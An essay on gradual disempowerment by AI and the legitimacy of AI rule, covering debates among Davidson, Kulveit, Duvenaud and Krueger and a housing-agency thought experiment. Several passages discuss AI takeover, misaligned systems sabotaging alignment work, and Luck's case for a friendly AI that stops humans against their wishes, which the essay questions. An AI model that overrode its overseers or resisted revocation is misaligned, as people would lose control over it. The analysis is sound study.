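A system aligned with the office, meaning the ministry's rules, targets and established practice, refuses, which looks like a safeguard. The same system might also obstruct a minister who won an election by promising to abolish the fund, because nothing in the ministry's routines calls for abolishing it. She would still sign the papers, but the ministry would carry on as before.

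A system aligned with citizens would have to combine their conflicting wishes. Tenants may want more homes, while people who live beside the building sites may not. Somebody would have to decide how much each group counts, and whoever did would hold much of the ministry's power.

The system does what its principal wants in all three cases. Kulveit described a similar choice for the United States in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If the government's AI systems serve the state in general, he expects officials to approve the systems' decisions as a formality and no human to have real power. If the systems serve the president, the republic turns into a personal dictatorship, which he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight.

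Giving individuals loyal AI assistants can also leave a bad incentive in place. In an interview published in January 2026 by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud gave the example of clickbait. Many viewers regret watching it, and its makers know what they are doing, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving each video maker an aligned AI system doesn't change that. Giving one to each viewer might help more, because an assistant that filtered out videos its user would later regret watching would make clickbait less profitable.

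### Would the people at the top lose power too?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, whose co-authors include Duvenaud and Kulveit, warns that aligning each AI system with its principal would not be enough. Davidson disagrees about how bad the result could be. He argues that if AI systems are aligned, the worst likely outcome is extreme power concentration, because the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advice and strong reasons to protect their own power.

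These leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. That makes cooperation easier to sustain than if they dealt with one another only once. Davidson suggests that even if they failed to cooperate, they could wait in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

Davidson also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. Gradual disempowerment might take years, and in that time people could use millions of very capable systems, thinking at more than 100 times human speed, to work on alignment. Fairly well-aligned systems would help make their successors better aligned. Badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, but that would be the more familiar danger of AI systems seeking power. He concedes that slight misalignment could last if alignment turned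 out to be very hard, or if people chose not to make their systems truthful.

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that a much stronger kind of alignment, with what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, would support Davidson's thesis. Davidson replied that even the weaker kind would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

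### Who can change the system's aims?

Kulveit mainly objects that an institution's AI systems will serve the institution rather than the people who nominally lead it. He thinks a leader is often more like the institution's servant, so it is a mistake to picture a few dozen people controlling states and large companies. For instance, a chief executive who stopped pursuing growth might soon lose the job.

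Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' aims, and why a system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. The second question is easier to answer, because institutions often reward something other than their formal purpose. If a housing ministry promotes officials for spending their whole budget by the end of the year, a system trained on its past decisions may learn to spend the budget whether or not anyone gets a home. But Kulveit has no good answer to the first question, because a leader who can have the system retrained is still its principal.

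However, a country that feared a coup would not want one person to have that ability. Duvenaud points out that someone who seizes power today has to win over many soldiers and commanders, whereas a robot army might obey whoever had administrator access. The obvious protection is to require several independent bodies to approve any change to the systems' aims. But if ten bodies must all agree, any one of them can block a reform, so stronger protection against a would-be dictator may also make it harder for elected leaders to correct the systems.

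Davidson's thesis therefore seems strongest for a company with a dominant owner or a state with a dominant ruler, and weaker for a constitutional government that divides power carefully. Letting a majority of the ten bodies approve a change would reduce the risk of deadlock but make a coup somewhat easier.

### What happened to the kings

Kulveit's comparison with the British monarch suggests that leaders' formal power could become ceremonial. Duvenaud says the monarchy changed gradually, as the important discussions and decisions moved to Parliament and the press.

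The commenter on Davidson's post who cited Charles I and James II against this comparison also pointed to the American and French revolutions. After those revolutions, British monarchs gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. The commenter concluded that the AI equivalent would be an ordinary AI takeover, with systems violently taking over some countries while others surrendered.

The commenter is right that Parliament won by force, but disuse of the royal veto also mattered. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and Parliament has not needed an army to prevent it. After force ended the Crown's ability to defy Parliament, habit made defiance seem absurd. For leaders to lose power to AI systems in the same way, something would have to take the place of force, perhaps dependence. A minister whose staff can no longer run the ministry without its AI system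 can't easily overrule that system, even if nobody has threatened her.

Another commenter argued that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed, because they relied on wealthy lords, who valued the royal court as a place to settle disputes and could remove an unpopular king. This points to a larger weakness in the analogy. Kings lost power to lords, merchants and politicians who had money, armed supporters and interests of their own, whereas a perfectly aligned AI system would have no interests that competed with its principal's. The analogy works only if an institution can have such interests apart from the people in it, and Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether it can.

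### Would leaders act on good advice?

Duvenaud calls truthful AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that it would be enough. Countries can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and companies grow more bureaucratic even though everyone has watched other companies do the same. He expects AI to help people coordinate while reducing their influence. The outcome may depend on whether people reach agreements while they still have enough influence to shape them.

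Arguing against his own view, Davidson identified a more specific obstacle. Suppose two countries want their AI systems to guarantee a treaty. One country's system must inspect the other's training data and code to make sure nothing is hidden. The other country refuses because the inspecting system might pass on its secrets. It would need to check that system first, but the first country would refuse an inspection for the same reason.

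David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects safe AI to be slower or less capable than unsafe AI. Companies could then know how to align their systems and still not do it, because a competitor using unsafe AI would overtake them. Krueger also suggested that leaders might accept a century of wealth and power and then let an AI system do as it likes. Davidson replied that this bargain involves misalignment, since a leader with an aligned system could hand over power to a system that kept pursuing the leader's wishes. Krueger disagreed, saying that people can face real trade-offs between what they want now and later.

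Davidson has the better argument about leaders. None of his critics convincingly explains how every leader would lose power to systems that loyally served them. Krueger argues persuasively that competition might lead leaders to use misaligned systems, but Davidson already regards that as dangerous.

His thesis is far less comforting for everyone else, who might not get the same quality of advice. Duvenaud expects that governments could keep fully loyal AI systems for themselves and leave the public with "hobbled civilian versions". A government has good reason to stop AI systems from helping people build bombs, but it might use the same controls to stop them from helping citizens organise an effective protest. A citizen's assistant could then give her excellent advice about her health and her job, but none about how to remove the government.

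### A personal representative for everyone

One proposed remedy is to give everyone an AI representative that argues for their interests in negotiations and politics. Davidson thinks this could solve many of the problems of overseeing an automated state. Kulveit and colleagues also recommended it, but Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that it would help only a little, because companies and governments would have AI systems too.

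Kulveit gives the example of suing a large company. The company can already afford better lawyers, but they are still human, so a clever opponent has a chance of outwitting them. If both sides use AI, the company can pay for a much stronger model and let it work on the case for longer. He also expects companies to gain more from AI than individuals do. A human brain is well suited to running one person's life, but a company has to spread its thinking across many brains, which loses information and slows decisions. AI systems could remove much of that disadvantage.

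For the sake of argument, Kulveit assigns 60% of the world's agency, or capacity to pursue goals, to individuals, 20% to corporations and 20% to states. Suppose AI doubles what individuals can do and multiplies what corporations and states can do by ten. Individuals then have 60 × 2 = 120 units, and the institutions have 40 × 10 = 400. The individuals' share is

120 ÷ (120 + 400) ≈ 23%.

Individuals are twice as capable as before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 23%. The new share depends only on the ratio between the two multipliers. If the institutions' multiplier is k times the individuals', individuals' share is 60 ÷ (60 + 40k). It stays at 60% when k is 1 and drops below half once k exceeds 1.5, so even a modest advantage for institutions would matter.

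The calculation also leaves out inequality between people. Suppose a rich minority holds 20 of the individuals' 60 units and can buy the same tenfold improvement as the institutions, while everyone else's capacity doubles. Individuals as a group then hold about 41% rather than 23%, but the share held by everyone outside the minority falls from 40% to about 12%.

Kulveit's percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has measured agency in this way. The split also treats companies as separate from the people who own them. Davidson would presumably count much of the companies' gain as a gain for shareholders. The calculation would then show power concentrating among some humans rather than all humans losing it.

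### What would make the multipliers equal?

Giving every citizen the same computing power would narrow the gap between people. One commenter on Kulveit's post proposed a government-run assembly in which equally powerful AI representatives, each adjusted to one citizen's values, debate under fixed rules. The commenter thought the government would have to ban private competition between AI systems, because rich or reckless people would otherwise pull ahead. This might work well under a government that wanted to share power. But the assembly should also be able to restrain the government, which may be difficult if the government runs the assembly's computers.

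Representatives must be loyal as well as capable. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes requiring AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models. Those companies could then compete to adapt the models to different users' interests, without the security risks of releasing the models to everyone. A citizen who distrusted a developer's idea of good advice could choose another provider. This would do much to prevent developers from giving the public deliberately weakened versions, but it would not give her as much computing power as a bank has.

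Kulveit expects companies to coordinate better than citizens even if both have equally capable AI systems, because companies can design their systems to share information and strategy, while each citizen's AI representative serves a different user. A commenter replied that representatives whose users shared the same values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. This may be the most promising way to narrow the gap. It is hard to organise 10,000 tenants against a large landlord today, but their AI representatives could agree on a common demand within minutes. They would find it harder to agree on issues that divided the tenants, such as whose flats to repair first.

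No one knows how much a stronger AI system helps in a negotiation. Kulveit's research group tried to measure this by having AI systems bargain with one another, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. The answer probably depends on the dispute. A cheap system might find every good argument against a parking fine, so a stronger system on the other side would have little advantage. A lawsuit over millions of documents would give the stronger system many more chances to win. Kulveit's best guess is that people need both AI representatives and something like a state that is itself aligned with empowering its citizens.

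### Aligning institutions together with AI systems

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time with what people value. The "stack" runs from individual users, through apps and companies, to markets and governments. A user may want meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users, its advertisers count views and investors look at quarterly revenue. An AI system perfectly aligned with the platform would increase daily use, even if that meant encouraging compulsive scrolling.

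Edelman and colleagues partly blame how institutions record what people want. A record of choices leaves out the reasons, so someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague, since a student who asks for exam answers might be helped either by getting them or by being refused. They propose "thick models of value", structured records that separate lasting values from impulses and slogans and include people's reasons for holding those values.

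Their main example is an earlier study in which a chatbot interviewed people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone might start by saying that the Bible forbids it and, after reflection, decide that the girl should have a chance to talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" to find the values the group considered wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

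The participants agreed to an impressive degree on such a divisive subject, but they had little at stake, since the result only concerned how a chatbot should talk to someone else. They might judge a process that decided their taxes less generously. The method also filters out whatever its designers regard as ideology. A believer who meant exactly what she said about the Bible could reasonably complain that the interview had replaced her value with a milder one. Whoever decides what counts as a value has some of the agenda-setting power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

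A better record of people's values also wouldn't give companies a reason to act on them. Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest AI intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much customers benefit. For example, a gym would earn money when its members stayed healthy, rather than when they paid for memberships they never used. This scheme addresses the incentive directly, but it needs a measure of well-being that companies can't manipulate. Without one, it would recreate Christiano's problem of AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. It also gives no influence to people who have nothing to spend.

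For governments, Edelman and colleagues propose AI representatives that use a record of constituents' values to respond to new situations faster than a vote would allow. They leave open how these representatives could stay democratically legitimate when they act too quickly for people to oversee. They also describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", and the fairness study tested only how to find out what people value. No government or large company has yet shown that it would act on those values when doing so was against its interests.

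### When handing over decisions would be better

Keeping humans in charge has drawbacks too, and Davidson argues that it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned system could be better in all these respects. He adds that delegation could increase people's effective control, much as someone may get more of what she wants by hiring a good lawyer than by arguing her own case.

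Suppose a benefits office decides a million claims a year, and its staff get 5% wrong while an aligned AI system would get 1% wrong. Keeping the staff as decision-makers would then mean 40,000 more wrong decisions every year. Anyone who wants to keep human decision-makers for their own sake has to explain why those claimants should be subjected to the extra errors.

Davidson compares people who insist on making the big decisions in such a world to a ten-year-old in charge. Duvenaud similarly compares them to a child performing surgery while visiting a parent's workplace, to explain why people will come under pressure to step aside. He also accepts that in a good future people have probably handed over most decisions. His condition is that people would, on reflection, approve of how the AI systems had run things if the systems ever asked them.

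The two are therefore closer than their disagreement about disempowerment suggests. But the comparison with children leaves out that children grow up and take over from their parents, and that courts and relatives can step in if the parents are cruel. People who had handed decisions to much more capable AI systems would not outgrow them, so they would need some other way to take those decisions back. Duvenaud's condition would not provide one, because people could disapprove and still be unable to change anything.

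Davidson's argument applies to systems with strong evidence of deep alignment, and he accepts that merely avoiding power-seeking may not be enough. How much evidence people need should depend on what they are giving up. A benefits office that has kept trained staff can return to human decisions, so it can reasonably start with a trial. A state that handed AI control of its army, or of the training of its next AI systems, might never be able to reverse the decision. It would also have to decide whom those systems should obey, because an army perfectly aligned with one minister would be dangerous even if it made no mistakes.

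## Could rule by AI systems be legitimate?

An AI system might make better decisions than officials and still have no right to make them. Legitimacy is the right to rule, not the ability to rule or to rule well. If good decisions alone conferred that right, a sufficiently capable AI system could rightfully govern people who had never agreed to it.

Suppose a city has 1,000 public flats to let each year and 10,000 households waiting for one. The law requires the city to give them to the households in greatest need. When officials allotted the flats, about 150 a year went to households in clearly less need than others on the list, and people who wrote fluent letters did unusually well. The city then hands the work to an AI agency. Retired caseworkers check a sample of its decisions and estimate that it makes 50 such mistakes a year and that good writers get no advantage.

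The agency rules people in a modest but real sense. A family that it turns down can't move in anyway, because the police would remove them. The city could give the agency any of three mandates:

1. The council decides how many points illness, overcrowding and time on the list are worth, and the agency applies those points.
2. The agency sets the points itself, but the council can dismiss it, and its mandate lapses every four years unless the council renews it.
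3. The agency sets the points, and nobody can dismiss it.

Erman's *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy* describes the promise of lower costs and more consistent decisions as the main reason for automating public work. That reason applies to all three mandates, but the right to decide may not extend to all of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* similarly concludes that delegating certain forms of decision-making to AI systems would damage political legitimacy.

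### Accepted rule and rightful rule

If the residents are happy with the agency, that shows that they accept its rule, but not that its rule is rightful. A family that the agency wrongly passed over may never find out, and a family that got a flat has little reason to complain. People can also resent an institution that is entitled to make its decisions, such as a tax office.

Survey results are mixed on how far people accept AI decision-makers. In 2021, IE University in Madrid surveyed 2,769 people in eleven countries. Among the European respondents, 51% favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom were opposed.

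*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment with 572 people that compared EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone and by both together. Participants thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

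These results are compatible if the people who want some AI members of parliament also want humans to stay in the majority. But neither survey included a question about a public agency with a measured record, and both came before ChatGPT made AI systems familiar, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

Public opinion may be more useful as a warning. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats resistance as a sign that nobody properly authorised a system, that its reasons are unclear or that people can't challenge its decisions. Protests outside the housing office would be a reason to look for one of these faults. A lack of protests would prove much less, since people rarely protest against mistakes they don't know about.

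*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy. Philosophers disagree about what gives anyone a right to rule, and the housing agency's legitimacy depends heavily on which account one accepts.

### Does deciding better give a right to decide?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the account most favourable to the agency. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority is justified if following its directives would help people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would.

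Every applicant already has a reason to let the neediest household go first. But she would be a poor judge of which household that is, because she knows little about the other 9,999 and wants the flat herself. She follows that reason better by accepting the agency's list than by relying on her own judgment, so the agency passes Raz's test more easily than the officials did.

This gives the agency only limited authority. A doctor who knew more than the agency about an illness might not have to defer to it about that illness. Raz also made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, even if they would decide badly. The agency might choose better flatmates for its tenants than they would, but that would not entitle it to make that choice for them.

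Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimacy for AI rule, but stresses that people must be able to assess the authority's record independently. The retired caseworkers can do this while the agency applies the council's points, because they can recognize a mistake. If the agency sets the points, it might decide that a child's asthma outweighs two years on the list. The caseworkers could disagree, but they would have no agreed standard for calling this a mistake.

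Rost is mainly concerned with a system far more capable than any human institution. It could influence the figures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those figures measure anything worthwhile. People would then have to rely on the system's own assessment of itself. The housing agency is far from that point as long as experienced caseworkers can redo its decisions.

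### Who made the agency the boss?

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing better is enough. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the argument that worries Estlund in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising the good outcomes.
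3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate if an elite of knowers rules.

Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He holds that rule must have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all reasonable ones. Reasonable people can doubt any proposed group of experts, for instance because its members may share a bias that nobody has discovered.

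A tenant could have the same doubt about the agency, because it may have learned from past allotments and the caseworkers looked only for mistakes they knew how to recognise. The best reply is that the officials had biases too, and made three times as many known mistakes. This is convincing if the agency only applies the council's points, because somebody has to apply them and it is hard to see why a reasonable person would insist on the officials if they do it worse.

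The reply is much weaker if the agency sets the points. Whether illness should count for more than overcrowding is partly a moral question, and reasonable people disagree about who, if anyone, is an expert on it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a 2016 case that Rost discusses. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but not to let the program determine the sentence.

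Democracies let experts make some important choices. Elected politicians have given central banks control over monetary policy, partly because politicians are tempted to favour short-term stimulus. But legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and eventually replace them. A council could delegate the points to the agency in the same way if it set a clear goal and could tell whether the agency was meeting it. Residents' equal votes for the council would still give them an equal, indirect say over housing. Under a permanent mandate, those votes would no longer affect how the agency allotted flats.

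Someone who cares only about results could reply that one vote among 200,000 almost never changes anything, while wrongly losing a flat can change a family's life. That is true of each voter separately, but together voters can remove a council that runs housing badly, and they could not remove the agency if its mandate were permanent.

### What would the city have to explain?

Suppose the agency's decisions are fair, but nobody outside the housing office can find out how it makes them. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) argues that this secrecy alone would undermine the agency's right to decide. People can't hold rulers to limits without knowing how they use their power, and they can't give informed permission for something hidden from them.

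Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to serve as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. One of them tells a passer-by to pick up some litter. She can't distinguish him from a man who has made up the job, so it is doubtful that his order gives her any reason to obey. The town failed to give him authority because authority has to be public to work.

On this view, the city owes an explanation mainly to its residents as a whole, not only to the families it refuses. It need not explain every decision in detail, but a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules and data the agency uses, and whether a different surname or a trivial difference in income would have changed the result. She should also be able to trace the decision to the people responsible for it.

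Explanations like these can reveal serious faults. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had received benefits. The explanation that emerged in court was that the system had estimated people's debts by averaging their income, a rule that Lazar writes it "had no business applying".

A tribunal can question a human caseworker and compare her answers with the file, even though she too may be unable to say exactly why one family struck her as desperate. The agency could also have a clear reason of the wrong kind. It might rank a family lower because households from the same postcode have often fallen behind with the rent. That pattern could hold on average and still be a poor reason to refuse a family that has always paid.

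People may also need help to use an explanation. The agency could tell an applicant what would have changed its decision, such as one more child in the household, or it could publish the details of how it works. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both approaches promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence. Most applicants, for example, would need an expert to understand the published details. Pamuk instead proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise how systems exercise power and that assign responsibility. American law still falls short of this because, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, its standards for giving reasons and for judicial review assume human officials.

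Explanation matters even more if the agency makes the rules. Lazar compares two people who make the same successful choices, one by following a horoscope and the other by understanding why the choices are right. Only the second fully runs her own life. A city that adopted the agency's points without understanding them would be more like the first person, even if the points worked well.

### The threat of algocracy

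Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. The workers understand that the aim is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that a series of sensible improvements, rather than machines seizing power, could make people similarly dependent on software for public decisions.

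He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either. Residents must be able to examine and criticise the factors the agency uses, not just know that it tries to favour the neediest households. They could do this with a short list of points that the council had debated, but probably not with a ranking that emerged from thousands of interacting factors.

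Danaher accepts that refusing to use such systems would have moral drawbacks. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office catch evaders, and careful design might make them less biased than people. If the city went back to the officials, about 100 more households a year would lose out to others in less need. Danaher is pessimistic about finding any arrangement that keeps both the benefits and public participation.

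The housing agency could partly resolve this problem by using a simpler version of its system that residents can follow. Suppose the simpler version makes 70 mistakes a year instead of 50. Accepting 20 more mistakes a year seems reasonable in return for a system that people could argue about and correct, though less so if a mistake left a family on the street instead of in a smaller flat.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) finds a gap in Danaher's argument. It argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the government's duties and the public's rights. A secretive minister, for example, fails in his duty to account for his actions. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the paper concludes that philosophers need a new explanation of what would be wrong with rule by algorithms.

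This objection does not help the city, because the council has duties to its residents and can't get rid of them by installing software. The objection is stronger against a critic of the permanent mandate, under which there might be no person or public body left with a duty to answer for the agency.

The people who build the agency could also gain more power than any official had. If 20 officials each allotted 50 flats, a prejudiced official affected 50 decisions, whereas an engineer who changes how the agency weighs illness affects all 1,000. Lazar makes this point about the company behind COMPAS, whose chief executive could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Danaher acknowledges that the threat might then come from an elite of programmers, which he finds no more reassuring.

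### Would a friendly AI still be a master?

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of a master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains the idea with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment. In Pettit's terms, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other cannot control that interference.

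The old housing officials could dominate applicants in this sense. An applicant who couldn't appeal had to stay on good terms with the official handling her case, even if he was always fair. An AI agency might free her from that if she can take its decision to an independent tribunal and residents can change its rules through the council, because its power over her would then be controlled. Pettit's account therefore allows such an agency to apply the council's points, and could allow it to set them if the council can dismiss it in practice.

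Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's account to argue against creating superintelligent AI, even if it were friendly. As Luck presents the argument, a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A friendly AI system might consult people and do what they asked, but citizens can control a government only because they can ultimately overthrow it. They could not overthrow a system much more intelligent than themselves, so they would live like the pets of a kind owner.

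Luck replies that the same reasoning would make it bad for a perfectly good God to exist, because nobody could overthrow God either. He then imagines that humanity grows decadent and plans to attack every civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A friendly AI system that can't act against human interests would let the attack go ahead, while one that can would stop it. Luck prefers the second system and concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

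His example shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters, but not that anyone needs a power that nobody can take back. Constitutional courts can stop a majority from persecuting a minority, yet people appoint the judges and can amend the constitution. Luck's case for a permanent master depends on knowing that the master will keep interfering only for the right reasons, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI system would be that kind of master.

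Sparrow's argument applies much less to an ordinary housing agency, because the city could switch off the agency's software. It would become relevant if the city lost that ability, even if the software were no cleverer. It is also debatable whether software without a will of its own can be a master in Pettit's sense. Even if it can't, whoever controls the software is still the master of an applicant who cannot appeal.

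### Is it an affront to be ruled by a machine?

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that much of what people object to in hierarchies is being set beneath another person. For example, an official's power over an applicant who has to please him would be objectionable even if he used it well. Democracy helps because everyone has an equal say over the officials.

A housing agency that has no standing as a person can't be her superior in this way. Being refused by it might be more like losing a lottery than taking orders. If equality between people were all that mattered, even a permanent mandate might be acceptable, because all residents would equally have no say over the agency.

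The conclusion depends on nobody using the agency to stand above others. In practice a company would maintain it and the council would pay for it, so both could gain power over applicants. The city could also insult people by how it used the machine. If it gave homeowners a human official to discuss their property taxes and left public housing applicants to software, the applicants could fairly complain that the city thought their cases less worthy of a person's time. (If AI systems had moral status, the agency might be a superior after all, but that would also raise the question of what people owed to it.)

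Equality between people is also only part of what they value in governing themselves. Lazar bases the right to rule on authorisation because it keeps people equal to those who hold power and lets a community shape the institutions that shape its members' lives. Replacing officials with a machine might satisfy the first concern, but residents under a permanent mandate would still have no say in who gets a home in their city. Kolodny's argument gives good reason to think the agency wouldn't be demeaning merely because it was a machine, but it isn't a good reason to give the agency a permanent mandate.

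### Which mandates each account allows

| What the right to rule requires | Agency applies the council's rules | Agency makes rules and the council can dismiss it | Agency makes rules permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do better by following it | Yes | Yes, where people can judge the results independently | Possible, but nobody could act on a worsening record |
| All qualified views could accept it | Yes | Perhaps, with a narrow task and a clear goal | No |
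| People have an equal say | Yes | Yes, indirectly | No |
| Citizens can find out how it uses its power | Yes, if the city explains the system | Yes, if the city can also explain the agency's rules | No, because citizens could not withdraw their permission |
| People can take part and understand | Yes, if the factors are open to criticism | Doubtful | No |
| Nobody has uncontrolled power over them | Yes, with effective appeals | Yes, if dismissal is a real option | No |
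| Nobody stands above anyone else | Yes | Yes, if no one gains power through the agency | Possibly, on the same condition |

An agency that applies rules made by people can be legitimate on all of these accounts. On most of them, it can also make some rules under a mandate people can withdraw. Its legitimacy therefore depends more on whether the council could dismiss it in practice than on whether it is a machine.

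### When is a mandate really revocable?

A legal power to dismiss the agency gives people control only if they are able to use it. Rost considers a system that has limited authority, needs its mandate renewed regularly, and can be suspended or dissolved by human institutions. He adds that suspending or dissolving it must not require abilities that the people responsible lack. A council that had to prove a fault in the agency's software before dismissing it would therefore have very little control over the agency.

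The council's power also depends on what happens if it does nothing. If the mandate continues until a majority votes to end it, a divided or distracted council will keep the agency by default. If the mandate lapses every four years, the agency's supporters have to make their case again. Rost cites the Roman dictators, who received emergency powers for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to leave and could make him suffer if he stayed. Software has no reputation to lose, so the city has more reason to rely on a fixed end date.

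A fixed end date is of little use, though, if the city has no trained staff to take over. Suppose that the agency gets worse and makes 300 mistakes a year, twice as many as the officials used to make. Going back to officials would prevent 150 mistakes a year. But it would take nine months to train new caseworkers. During that time, 750 households would wait longer for a flat. If the council counts a delay as being as bad as a mistake, it would take

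750 ÷ 150 = 5 years

for the change to pay off. A council facing an election in two years would probably keep the agency. If the city had enough trained staff to take over within a month, only about 83 households would have to wait, and the change would pay off in less than seven months. The agency's legal mandate is the same in both cases, but only in the second is it easy to revoke. The city could find out which case it is in by having people allot the flats in one district for a month each year.

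Voters might choose to give the agency a permanent mandate, perhaps because they distrusted every future council. Their vote would show that they accepted the agency, but it couldn't give permission for people who were still children or who moved to the city later. Lazar compares political authorisation with consent, which people can withdraw. On that view, a majority can authorise the agency only as long as later majorities are free to withdraw the authorisation.

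Even if its mandate were easy to revoke, an agency that obeyed only the council would move opposition supporters to the bottom of the list if told to, like the ministry's system that served its minister. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials being able to resist from the inside. The council should therefore not be the only body able to stop the agency. A court that could suspend it at any applicant's request would replace some of the resistance that officials used to provide.

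## Should institutions serve only human interests?

Suppose residents keep firm control of the city's procurement office, which has to choose a supplier of school meals. The cheapest bidder buys eggs from caged hens and lets fertiliser run into the river. A more expensive bidder does neither. The residents can choose either one, but their control of the office doesn't settle whether the hens should count for their own sake or only because some residents feel sorry for them.

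### What the law already protects

Governments already look after some interests besides those of living people. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) cites the Act as proof that caution about uncertain minds can become enforceable policy. The word "enforceable" overstates the Act's power, because a minister has to respond to the committee's report but doesn't have to change the policy.

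Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can advise public bodies but can't overrule them. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians to speak for it, but left existing rights to use its water in place.

These laws give non-human interests and future people little weight against money. They also leave open why those interests count. A parliament may protect hens because hens suffer or because voters dislike cruelty. A river feels nothing, but Māori communities along the Whanganui regard that river as an ancestor. A government that cared only about living people could have passed all three laws.

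### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism", meaning bias towards one's own species and against others. *Science and Speciesism* explains that critics of this bias start from the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whatever species has them. If a hen's distress in a cage is comparable to a child's distress in a cramped room, an institution can't dismiss the hen's distress just because of her species. The principle still allows institutions to treat hens and people differently. A hen has no interest in voting, and Singer accepts that killing a person is usually worse than killing an animal, because a person has plans for the future.

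The principle can give an unwelcome answer. Suppose a firefighter can save either a dog or a baby whose brain damage will leave it with a simpler mental life than the dog's. If only the interests of the two count, she has at least as much reason to save the dog. The parents' grief might give her more reason to save the baby, but most people would save the baby even if it were an orphan. But mental capacities clearly matter to some extent. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a teacher's outline of the best-known reply to Singer, points out that people would not make the same effort for someone in a permanent vegetative state.

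### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bernard Williams replies in his essay "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains that Williams rejected the idea that anything could be important from a viewpoint outside human life. Being human matters to humans, and so do sentience and reason. Someone who cares only about sentience and reason is therefore no better justified than someone who also cares about humanity.

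Williams imagined aliens who are cleverer and better than humans and conclude that the universe would be better off without humans. Someone who ranks beings by their qualities might have to side with the aliens. Williams thought people could fairly resist out of loyalty to their own kind, much as a small culture might resist a stronger one that wanted to absorb it.

Loyalty to humans looks worse when humans have more power. Suppose one of the aliens is stranded on Earth and needs the last hospital bed, and so does a human who is much less ill. Loyalty is a reason to give the bed to the human. A hospital that reasoned this way about ethnic groups would be a disgrace, so anyone who agrees with Williams has to explain why favouring our own species is different.

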